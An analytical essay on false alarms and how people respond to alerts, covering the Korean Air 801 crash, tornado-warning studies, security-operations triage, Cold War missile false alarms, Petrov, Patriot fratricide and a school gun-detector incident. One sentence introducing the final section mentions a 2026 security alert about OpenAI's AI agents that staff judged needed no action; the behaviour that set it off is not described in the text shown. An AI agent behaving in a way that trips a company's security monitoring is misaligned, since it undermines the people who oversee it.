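Guam's approach radar had low-altitude warning software that covered a radius of 55 nautical miles. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), local staff and the FAA had arranged for new software that blocked all warnings within 54 nautical miles of the radar. This left warnings only in a one-mile-wide ring far from the airport, less than 4% of the original area. The FAA said the change was a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings.

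The temporary change lasted two and a half years. Technicians prepared it in March 1993, and it took effect in February 1995. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) notes that nobody documented the agreement behind it. FAA evaluators noticed in July 1995 that the warnings were off, but they recorded this only for information, because no policy required anyone to correct it. Their evaluation referred to a notice telling pilots about the change, but investigators could not find one. New software in April 1996 copied the old settings, and a second evaluation in April 1997 did not mention the problem.

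The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reproduces the investigators' conclusion that a working system would have given the approach controller a visual and audible warning about 64 seconds before impact. They judged this enough time for the controller to alert the airport tower, the tower to radio the crew, and the crew to climb. They listed the blocked warnings as a contributing factor. They gave the probable cause as the captain's poor preparation and execution of the approach, and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him.

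Nobody can be sure that the warning would have saved the aircraft. By the times in the accident report, it would have sounded at about 1:41:22, in the middle of a 16-second call between the approach controller and a center in Oakland. The controller would then have had to reach the crew through the tower, because they had already switched to its radio frequency. After years of warnings that were usually false, he might also have been slow to believe this one. The investigators had no way to measure that effect as precisely as they could calculate the time of the warning.

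Raw data protects against a bad or missing alert only while someone is looking at it. The controller had the raw radar picture, which is the usual explanation for the absence of a cry-wolf effect. But he told investigators that he stopped following the flight after handing it over to the tower, although he was still responsible for watching it on radar. The tower controller had a new radar display that the FAA had not yet certified for use.

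A separate en route warning system was still working. It showed a visual warning, without a sound, about six seconds before the crash.

The FAA restored the full warnings 17 days after the crash and adjusted their settings, but the system still gave about 18 nuisance warnings a day. At that rate, a working system would have produced about 16,000 nuisance warnings while the block was in force. If each had taken ten seconds to dismiss, controllers would have spent about 45 hours on them. Even if the warning for flight 801 had been the only true one in that time, a good chance of saving 228 lives would far outweigh those hours under the cost rule, so a PPV of 1 in 16,000 would not by itself have justified switching the system off. The calculation leaves out any effect on controllers' attention, and the unadjusted system may have given far more nuisance warnings.

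The false warnings on Guam led the people running the system to remove the warnings, so controllers had no true warning to respond to or ignore. A study that measures responses to alerts, like the one at the five facilities, can't detect this effect because a blocked alert leaves no record.

Other sites besides Guam had gaps. The FAA checked all 193 sites with the warning system and found one in Fayetteville, North Carolina, where nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar. Test flights at 23 sites then revealed a previously unknown blocked area at Florence, South Carolina. Without these checks, staff at both places could have kept treating the absence of an alert as a sign of safety.

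Ten years later, Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended a safer way to suppress alerts. A controller could silence an alert about a situation she already knew about, but the alert would return if further criteria were met. They also recommended making alerts more prominent as a situation becomes more urgent. The evidence for such graded alerts is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from giving student pilots three levels of alert instead of two.

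### Tornado warnings and casualties

Most people who receive a tornado warning have no radar display and no duty to monitor the sky. The US National Weather Service issues warnings for about 70% of confirmed tornadoes (the hit rate), and about 25% of its warnings are correct (the PPV). Meteorologists use the term "false alarm ratio" for the share of warnings that are false, which is 100% minus the PPV, or about 75% here.

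In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter looked for a cry-wolf effect by comparing tornado deaths and injuries in places with different false alarm ratios. Their statistical model allowed for how strong the tornadoes were, how common they were in the area and how much notice people had. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent local warnings had been false.

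The study's strength is that it measures the harm that warnings are meant to prevent, but it doesn't show what anybody did after a warning. Tornadoes may also be hard to survive in the same places where they are hard to predict, for instance because they come at night or because many people live in mobile homes. The researchers could adjust only for the differences they measured.

The finding matters because forecasters can choose their threshold. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters' skill had not changed in recent years, but that they had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. This reduced false alarms, but forecasters also missed more tornadoes and gave less notice. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit because a tornado is more likely to kill people in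 a place that has had many false alarms.

Whether this trade saves lives depends on how many more people respond. Suppose forecasters used to warn of 70% of tornadoes and now warn of 60%. The share of people who take shelter after a warning would have to rise by a sixth to keep the same number of people safe, even if warnings still came as early as before. If false alarms don't affect whether people take shelter, the higher threshold only means fewer warnings.

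### What residents believe about false alarms

For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto ran four online surveys with 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. About a quarter lived in mobile homes. Participants estimated how often local tornado warnings were false, rated the warnings' accuracy, and reported whether they had acted after a warning, for example by moving to a safe part of the house or collecting supplies. The researchers used zip codes to match each person with the official record of their county's warnings over the previous five years.

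On average, participants estimated the false alarm ratio at 36% to 39%, but the actual average for their counties was 87% to 88%. Their estimates were almost unrelated to their counties' actual ratios, with a correlation of about 0.01 in both pairs of surveys.

The chemical-plant participants, by contrast, learned their alarm's PPV fairly well, but they had 100 practice trials with feedback. The average county in the tornado surveys had fewer than 13 warnings in five years, too few for even an attentive resident to learn much. The small number of warnings also makes the official county false-alarm ratios unreliable, because they partly reflect chance. If every warning everywhere had an 87% chance of being false, about one in five counties with 12 warnings would have only false alarms by luck. About 30% of the participants lived in counties where every warning had been false.

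Residents also define false alarms differently from forecasters. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado occurred, if nobody could confirm one, or if it came at a different place or time than predicted. Lim and colleagues describe a national survey of 804 people by Trainor and colleagues (2015), in which definitions varied widely. Some people called a warning false if their own property had not been at risk, and others thought a false alarm was one set off by accident. A family that took shelter may well call a warning false if the tornado passed ten miles away, even though the forecaster considers it correct.

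The family has a point, because even in a county with excellent forecasters, almost all the warnings they receive will be false alarms for their own home. Suppose that 25% of warnings are followed by a tornado (a PPV of 25%), and that each tornado hits 1% of the homes in the warned area. Each home then has a 0.25% chance of being hit after a warning. A family should still take shelter if being hit while unsheltered would be at least 400 times as bad as wasting a few minutes, as it surely would be in a mobile home.

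Participants did not seem to have a clear figure in mind for the warnings' accuracy, and many of their answers may have been guesses. They rated the warnings as about 65% accurate, which seems to fit an average false alarm ratio of 36% to 39%, but people who gave a high false alarm ratio did not give a lower accuracy.

### Why the tornado studies disagree

Lim and colleagues found that neither a county's actual false alarm ratio for tornado warnings nor its number of warnings predicted whether people reported taking protective action. People who perceived a higher false alarm ratio were more likely to report acting, with the odds rising by just under 1% for each extra percentage point.

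Earlier studies had found the opposite. According to Lim and colleagues, Trainor's survey found that people took less protective action in counties with higher actual false-alarm ratios, although those ratios did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Outcome | Where false alarms were more common |
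|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Reported action | Less action |
| Jauernic and van den Broeke | Perceived ratio | Seeking shelter | Less likely |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Reported action | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Reported action | More action |

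In the southeastern surveys, acting on warnings may lead people to perceive more false alarms, rather than the other way around. Someone who has gone to the basement five times for nothing may remember false alarms that someone who never responds would hardly notice. People who follow the weather closely might also both shelter more and notice more errors. Either explanation would also fit the finding that people who thought the warnings more accurate were more likely to act.

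The lack of a detectable effect from the actual false alarm ratio is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates were imprecise. In both pairs of surveys, they leaned toward more action in counties with more false alarms. But judging by the published significance levels, the second pair is also compatible with the odds of taking action being only half as high in a county where every warning was false as in one where none was, and even a smaller reduction could kill people.

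Trainor's combination of results is the hardest to explain, because a false alarm ratio that people don't know about seems unlikely to change what they do. People may respond to their experience of false alarms without being able to estimate the ratio, or the counties may have differed in some other way. The second explanation would also weaken the casualty study, which relied on the same kind of comparison. The casualty figures are the best reason to take the cry-wolf effect seriously here, but they don't establish it.

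People's predictions of their own responses were mixed. After a false alarm, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they would be more critical of them. 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Participants also felt more relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and no more anger than during a warning. This may be why false alarms do less damage to tornado warnings than to a beeping monitor, since people who sheltered unnecessarily learn that their home is undamaged.

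### Security analysts and their alerts

Axelsson expected security officers to learn to ignore intrusion alarms that were nearly always false, but he had to rely on evidence from other industries. Analysts in security operations centers now receive a stream of software alerts about possible attacks, and they decide whether to close each one or escalate it for further investigation.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) summarizes interviews and surveys in which security analysts complain of too many alerts, erratic alert quality and too little context. These accounts describe what analysts find difficult, but they can't show how many attacks analysts missed as a result.

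The lack of context matters because an alert can correctly report network activity that is harmless. Suppose a rule flags any computer that tries to connect to hundreds of others within a minute. An intruder looking for a way in might do this, but so might the company's own maintenance software every night. The alert about the maintenance software is correct under the rule, much as a conflict alert is valid when the controller has already turned the aircraft. A team that counts it as a false positive will report a lower PPV than a team that counts it as correct because the rule worked as written. An analyst could close the alert in seconds if it showed who owned the computer and what maintenance was scheduled. Without that information, she may have to find a colleague to ask.

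Chowdhury and Tanvir propose showing analysts a corrected probability that each alert is an attack, along with a recommendation that weighs the harm of missing an attack against the harm of a needless escalation. They assume that missing an attack is ten times as bad, so the recommendation is to escalate any alert with a probability above 1/11, or about 9%. The same method of setting a threshold applies to any detector. They tested the proposal on a public collection of labelled network traffic, using two detection programs and three decision rules.

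| Simulated display | Rule for escalating an alert |
|---|---|
| Label only | Uncorrected probability of at least 50% |
| Misleading confidence score | Uncorrected probability of at least 70% |
| Corrected probability and recommendation | Corrected probability of at least 9% |

The misleading score led to more missed attacks than the label alone, and the recommendation cut the weighted total of errors by orders of magnitude. But no analysts took part. The simulation calculated what would happen if people followed the 70% rule, which is an assumption about how they react to a confidence score. It also scored the rules with the same ten-to-one weighting of errors that set the 9% threshold, so the recommendation was almost certain to do best. A safety rule that escalates alerts with a probability between 45% and 55%, even if they fall below the threshold, had no effect because those alerts are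 all above 9%.

The simulation still illustrates that an accurate probability doesn't tell an analyst what to do. She may close an alert marked "30%" because it is probably false, even though she should escalate it given these costs. But among alerts near the 9% threshold, she may escalate ten false ones for each real attack, and the cost rule assumes that somebody has time for all of them. The corrected probabilities also apply only where attacks are as common as in the test data. On a real network where attacks are much rarer, an alert marked "30%" could have a true probability well below 9%.

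### When false alarms wear people down

| Operator | What she can see without the alert | What she learns afterward | What a check costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route controller | The aircraft on radar | Whether they came too close, within minutes | Usually a glance |
| Resident under a tornado warning | Often nothing until the storm is near | Perhaps whether a tornado hit nearby | Minutes that she may need for shelter |
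| Security analyst | Records of network activity, often without context | Often nothing about an alert she closed | Seconds to hours |

Controllers have the advantage in every column, so we can't tell from their steady response to true alerts which advantage matters most. An FAA rule also requires them to evaluate each conflict alert without delay, which may keep them responding whatever they think of the system. The laboratory evidence suggests that ease of checking matters most. In the chemical-plant experiments, participants who could check alarms quickly hardly ever ignored them until their workload increased. A security team might therefore gain more from listing the computer's owner and maintenance schedule beside each alert than from a modest cut in false alarms.

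Feedback about false alerts may not always help. A controller who quickly learns that an alert was false can keep watching the radar, so learning this does her little harm. A resident relies mainly on the warning. The people in the southeastern surveys thought most warnings were true, and that mistake may have encouraged them to take shelter. Telling them only that 87% of local warnings had been false could lead some to stay where they were, although sheltering would still be the right choice. A forecaster who published the ratio would also need to explain why spending a few minutes in the basement is still worthwhile when most warnings are false.

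## Missile and air-defence warnings

Officers who watch for a nuclear missile attack cannot compare past warnings with real attacks, as forecasters can with tornadoes, because no such attack has ever happened. Every attack warning so far has been false, but officers cannot conclude from this that the next one will be. They have to work out what caused an alert, usually within minutes.

### Two routes for the same data

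By 1979 the United States had satellites that detected the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars that tracked the missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, calls the cross-check between the two a critical feature of the design. The two kinds of sensor detect different physical effects, so the same disturbance is unlikely to fool both.

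Computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado, combined the data. NORAD sent the results to the Pentagon's command center, a backup center in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. All four command posts also received data directly from the satellites and from a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so an officer who doubted NORAD's figures could look at the data from some of the sensors.

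When the data were ambiguous, the command posts discussed them in a conference call. Hart and Goldwater counted the calls held from January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers as well | 4 |
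| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

Officers discussed a possible threat about twice a week, and none turned out to be an attack. Even 147 false alarms in a row rule out only a probability above about 2% that a given alarm is real, so the true probability could still be 1% or one in a million.

Soviet test launches gave duty officers practice at recognizing missiles. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memo from the defense secretary to President Carter, explains that officers quickly dismissed most of these launches because the missiles were heading in a harmless direction. The tests could show how well the satellites detected a missile, but not how often a screen showing many missiles meant war.

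### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On November 9, 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning system, and the computers sent the warning to the other command posts. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes this to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), based on declassified documents, calls the story of a wrong tape a distortion. Software for testing the computers had somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

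NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the attack was simulated. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Brown's account of their checks to the national security adviser. The screen showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none of them and the satellites had not detected their launches. Both systems were working normally, so a broken sensor did not explain the missing detections.

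Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute. Brown wrote that the officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to express confidence that no attack was under way. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard.

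The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that officers were skeptical from the start because tension with the Soviet Union was low. They were right to consider this, because low tension meant a lower base rate of real attacks. According to the National Security Archive, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have reacted more dangerously if tension had been high or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the same time. A real test launch during a simulated attack could have seemed to confirm the attack.

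NORAD moved software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Before that site opened, test data passed as real twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how, on March 6, 1980, an operator in Australia followed a wrong instruction and set a switch that sent test data out as real. The testers had notified all the users 72 hours earlier and kept a telephone line open to them, so they learned of the mistake at once. These officers knew in advance that this failure could happen, and nobody launched an aircraft.

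### June 1980: a failing chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter, gives the timing. SAC's display showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles after 12 minutes, and soon afterward 220 that had supposedly already landed.

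Hart and Goldwater report that the officers said they judged the data false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. When SAC phoned NORAD, the staff there had no sign of an attack. The faulty chip was on the outgoing line, so NORAD's own screens were correct, but NORAD had no display of the data it was sending out.

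Brown told Carter that the appropriate people recognized the false indication within two to three minutes, but SAC's alert lasted 33 minutes. Part of the delay came from the procedure for ending the alert. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This triggered preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a military talking paper, records that the Atlantic Command also incorrectly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles during the incident.

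On June 6, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. SAC started its engines again but ended the alert after 17 minutes. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences, while GAO lists this incident as a fifth. Four is probably right, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, notes that officers kept the incident below the level of a threat assessment conference.

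### Which check would have worked

Checking the direct sensor data showed that the November and June warnings were false, because the errors arose after the sensors had collected the data. This check would have been less useful in the other two incidents that led to threat assessment conferences.

| Date | Cause | Where the error lay |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | A radar detected a falling rocket body and reported a missile launch | In interpreting a real object |
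| November 9, 1979 | Simulated data entered the live system | In NORAD's computers |
| March 15, 1980 | The Soviet Union launched four missiles for troop training | In the estimated path of a real missile |
| June 3, 1980 | A chip altered outgoing messages | In communications |

In October the radar's report was wrong, so an officer needed evidence from a different kind of sensor. In March the missiles were real, and both satellites and radars could detect them, but officers needed to know where one of them was going. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that that missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Another sensor that only confirmed the launch would not have helped officers work out the target.

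These incidents can frighten even people who have no decision to make. Odom received the October warning by phone at four in the morning, and it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

SAC's decision to start the engines was reasonable even though the warning was almost certainly false. Bombers on the ground could be destroyed within minutes, whereas starting their engines took little effort and was easy to reverse, so even a tiny chance of attack justified it. Hart and Goldwater called the decision prudent. The argument is weaker if the other side can see the preparations and mistake them for an attack. Journalists asked Pentagon officials about such a chain reaction, and one official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

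Brown assured the public that there was "no chance" of an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer data. In private, he told Carter that the June failures had weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation very serious. He also wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead officers to ignore a real one. The quick recoveries do not show whether officers would have ignored a real warning, because they never received one. Hart and Goldwater questioned whether officers could have handled a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of false data.

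After June, NORAD replaced the blank attack warnings with ordinary test messages and installed a display of its outgoing data. SAC's duty officers were told to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Knowing how to check an alert was more useful to them here than knowing an error rate would have been.

### Petrov's decision in September 1983

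Soon after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the high political tension of that month, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Earlier in September, the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

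The satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. RFE/RL reports that Petrov's orders were to pass such a warning up the chain of command, but he judged it false. Investigators later traced the false alarm to a satellite, Cosmos 1382, which had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as launches, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Programmers then rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. The five reports shared one cause, so the later ones added little evidence to the first.

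Petrov gave three reasons for his decision. The main one, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, was that an American attack would have begun with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars showed nothing.

The third reason is the strongest, but he may not have had it when he made up his mind. Ground radars can detect a missile only after it rises above the horizon, which according to Physics Today happens minutes after the satellite report. Until then, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way, so the lack of a radar detection became good evidence only once the missiles should have been visible.

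The first two reasons partly undermine each other. If the satellites were unreliable, they might have detected only five of the missiles in a large attack. Petrov expected a barrage because of briefings about American plans, and those briefings could also have been wrong.

Probability gives a sounder basis for his distrust of the system. Suppose the chance of an American first strike in 1983 was 1%, the satellites were certain to detect one, and they also gave one false attack report a year. The odds that a report was true would then have been 0.01 to 1, or 1 to 100. Now suppose the satellites would have shown five missiles in only one in 20 real attacks, but in half of all false reports. A report of five missiles would then multiply the odds by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, lowering them to 1 to 1,000.

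If the satellites gave a false attack report only once in a century, however, the odds of an attack would have been even before Petrov considered the number of missiles and 1 to 10 afterward, or a 9% chance. Nobody knows the right figures, but the example shows how much his conclusion depended on the false-alarm rate. He is not known to have used a measured rate, but he did have technical knowledge of the system. The Sun Journal reports that he had worked on the country's first early-warning satellites.

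The consequences also favored caution about retaliating, since launching missiles on a false warning would have started a nuclear war, and launching them on a true one would not have stopped the missiles already in flight. The case for withholding the warning is less clear. Petrov could have reported it along with his doubts, as the American conferences allowed officers to do. Whether that would have been safer depends on how his superiors would have reacted. RFE/RL writes that they would have approved a counterstrike, but nobody can know this.

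Petrov was right, but that alone does not make his reasoning good. If the same five signals had come from real missiles, he would have had the same briefings and doubts, and would presumably have made the same decision. His decision should be judged by what he knew at the time, which gave him good grounds for thinking the warning false but much weaker grounds for certainty. He also needed some luck, because he did not know about the reflections.

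What we know of Petrov's reasoning comes largely from what he told journalists years later. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) quotes his remark to the Washington Post about "a funny feeling in my gut", and RFE/RL repeats it. Because both quote the same interview, neither confirms the other. Petrov may have remembered his reasons accurately, but he gave them after learning that he was right, and someone in that position can easily confuse what he knew when he decided with what he learned a few minutes later. No public Soviet report comparable to Hart and Goldwater's sets out the timing.

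### Patriot crews who believed the machine

The opposite mistake occurred with American Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003. A Patriot battery uses radar to track aircraft and missiles, and its software classifies each one by features such as speed and flight path. The crew can then fire missiles at a threat or let the system fire automatically.

On March 23, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) that the software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The battery's operators fired because they believed they were defending themselves.

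The classification criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. In effect, the software had a low threshold for a danger with a very low base rate.

The crew had a second check, an electronic system that sends a signal to an aircraft and receives a reply if it is friendly. The Tornado sent no reply, probably because its equipment had lost power. A missile would not have replied either, so the missing reply was evidence of a threat, but the strength of that evidence depended on how often allied aircraft failed to reply.

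*Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005), written for the US board that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that even a very rare failure could lead a Patriot battery to fire on a friendly aircraft, because the batteries had so many chances to observe one. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were about 60 Patriot deployments, which made millions of such observations possible.

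Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly classified one sortie in 1,000 as an anti-radiation missile, and that one allied aircraft in 20 failed to answer. Of 41,000 sorties, 41 would be misclassified, and about two of those would also not reply. If Iraq fired one such missile during the war, the chance that an alert with no reply was a real missile (its PPV) would be about 33%. If there was only a one-in-ten chance that Iraq would fire even one, the PPV would be about 5%. The crew would have needed intelligence about Iraq's weapons to know which figure was closer.

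The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The British board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but did not focus on the threats in Iraq or on recognizing false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The students in the automation-bias experiments could read reliable gauges, but this crew had no quick way to confirm whether the alert was correct.

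On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootings for the US Army, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that misclassified tracks had already appeared in operational tests. The Army had evidence of the problem but did not use it to train crews adequately.

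The Defense Science Board found three main shortcomings. The systems for identifying friendly aircraft worked poorly, air-defense units did not share enough information, and Patriot's operation was too automatic for the conditions in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training. The British board also criticized the training, the lack of communications, and the rules of engagement, which let a crew fire in self-defense at a misclassified aircraft.

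Giving crews more control would have had drawbacks. The same batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and a heavy missile attack might leave no time for a crew to examine each track. Training crews to doubt every classification could also have led to deaths, so they needed to know which ones to doubt.

### What incident reports leave out

Investigators choose which incidents to study by their outcome. Petrov became famous because he rejected a warning that proved false, and the Patriot crews faced inquiries because they accepted classifications that proved wrong. An officer who ignores a false warning out of laziness makes the same correct decision as Petrov, but investigators are unlikely to write a report praising her judgement.

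Incidents alone also do not establish a rate. Hart and Goldwater's conference counts are an exception, but even they could not say how often NORAD's equipment had generated false data, because NORAD kept no records of such faults before June 1980. Its spokesmen guessed that they happened two or three times a year. Five years later, GAO found that false events at NORAD had not stopped.

Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft, so 18% of its 11 engagements were mistakes. This percentage leaves out alerts on which crews did not fire. To calculate how often crews wrongly believed an alert, investigators would also need every misclassified track on which a crew held its fire, including those whose classification changed back to friendly before anyone had to decide.

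## A school gun detector and an AI company's security alert

Maryland's Inspector General for Education could report what share of alerts from a gun detector in Baltimore County's schools had needed no police response, which the Patriot investigators could not do for their system. In one case, people acted on a false alert, and police pointed guns at a student who had been holding a bag of chips. Staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the opposite mistake in the summer of 2026. They looked into a correct alert about the company's AI agents and advised that nothing needed to stop.

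### Kenwood High School, October 20, 2025

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like guns. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes two human checks. If the software's score passes a threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the images and decide whether to forward them. School officials then decide whether to involve the police.

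On the evening of October 20, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
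| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives |

Police approached with guns drawn and detained all four teenagers, none of whom had a weapon. According to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*, officers searched one of the students. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts the students' allegation that officers handcuffed and searched all four.

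The principal made her report 11 minutes after the safety staff canceled the alert. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports the Inspector General's explanation that the principal had opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told them she noticed that text only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had already cleared the grounds.

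In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer gives a harsher account, describing the principal as overriding the cancellation. If the Inspector General is right, the principal had not seen the cancellation, so she could not have knowingly overridden it.

Under the district's procedure, only the central safety office validates or cancels alerts, and other staff receive them just for information. The procedure was evidently easy to misunderstand. The Banner reported that the district's spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, and later clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with the central safety staff.

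### One picture, passed along three times

The district says the first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description doesn't mention that software had flagged the object, or that three people had looked at the images and rejected the alert. Those facts would have changed its meaning. The report may have sounded well supported because it had passed from the principal to the school's officer and then to the precinct. But none of these people is known to have seen a gun for themselves, and they all relied on the same footage, so an officer who treated the principal's call as a second witness would have counted the same evidence twice.

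How much the responding officers knew is disputed. The police department said they acted proportionately on the information they had. The students allege that the principal sent a screenshot to the school's officer, who forwarded it to police, and that the responding officers had the screenshot but did not examine it before drawing their guns. They also allege that one officer said "It's the Omnilert" after the search. If the officers knew on the way to the school that the alert came from Omnilert, they had good reason to ask whether anyone had reviewed it.

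The answer was available inside the police department. The Banner reports that ten of the fifteen people who received the alert worked for the police. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the Inspector General also found that the district loses control of alert notifications once police are involved. The safety office could cancel an alert in its own system, but cancelling it did not recall the police.

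The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts. He also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that school executives and police have training twice a year. With fewer recipients, fewer people could act on a canceled alert. Switching to the app will help only if someone studying the picture can't miss the cancellation.

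The district told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it had no attendance logs to prove it. Investigators found that staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and trained nobody individually. The district says it retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. Training on whom to call addresses the failure at Kenwood more directly than training on error rates would have, though a principal who knew how rarely an alert needed the police might have tried harder to reach the safety office first.

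The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials on November 17, 2026, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. They allege unlawful searches and negligence, and no court has ruled on those claims. They seek damages and a court order barring the district from using such detectors until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The district told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

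The Inspector General found no racial bias in the detector because, The Banner reports, the software looks at objects and does not consider a person's race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, since software can err more often for one group even when race isn't an input. Testing for this requires comparing false alerts across groups, as the National Physical Laboratory did for face recognition. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which inspecting the software can't show.

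### Were 99% of the alerts false?

The students' complaint cites the Inspector General for its claim that more than 99% of alerts were false. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports the claim as more than 99% false positives "that did not require a police response". The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* omitted the phrase about a police response and reported an official finding that 99% of alerts had been false positives.

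Matthews describes a narrower finding. Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that it did forward to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police. (The Banner independently reports the second figure. The first comes from Matthews alone, in an article that Newsweek says its staff produced with an AI assistant.)

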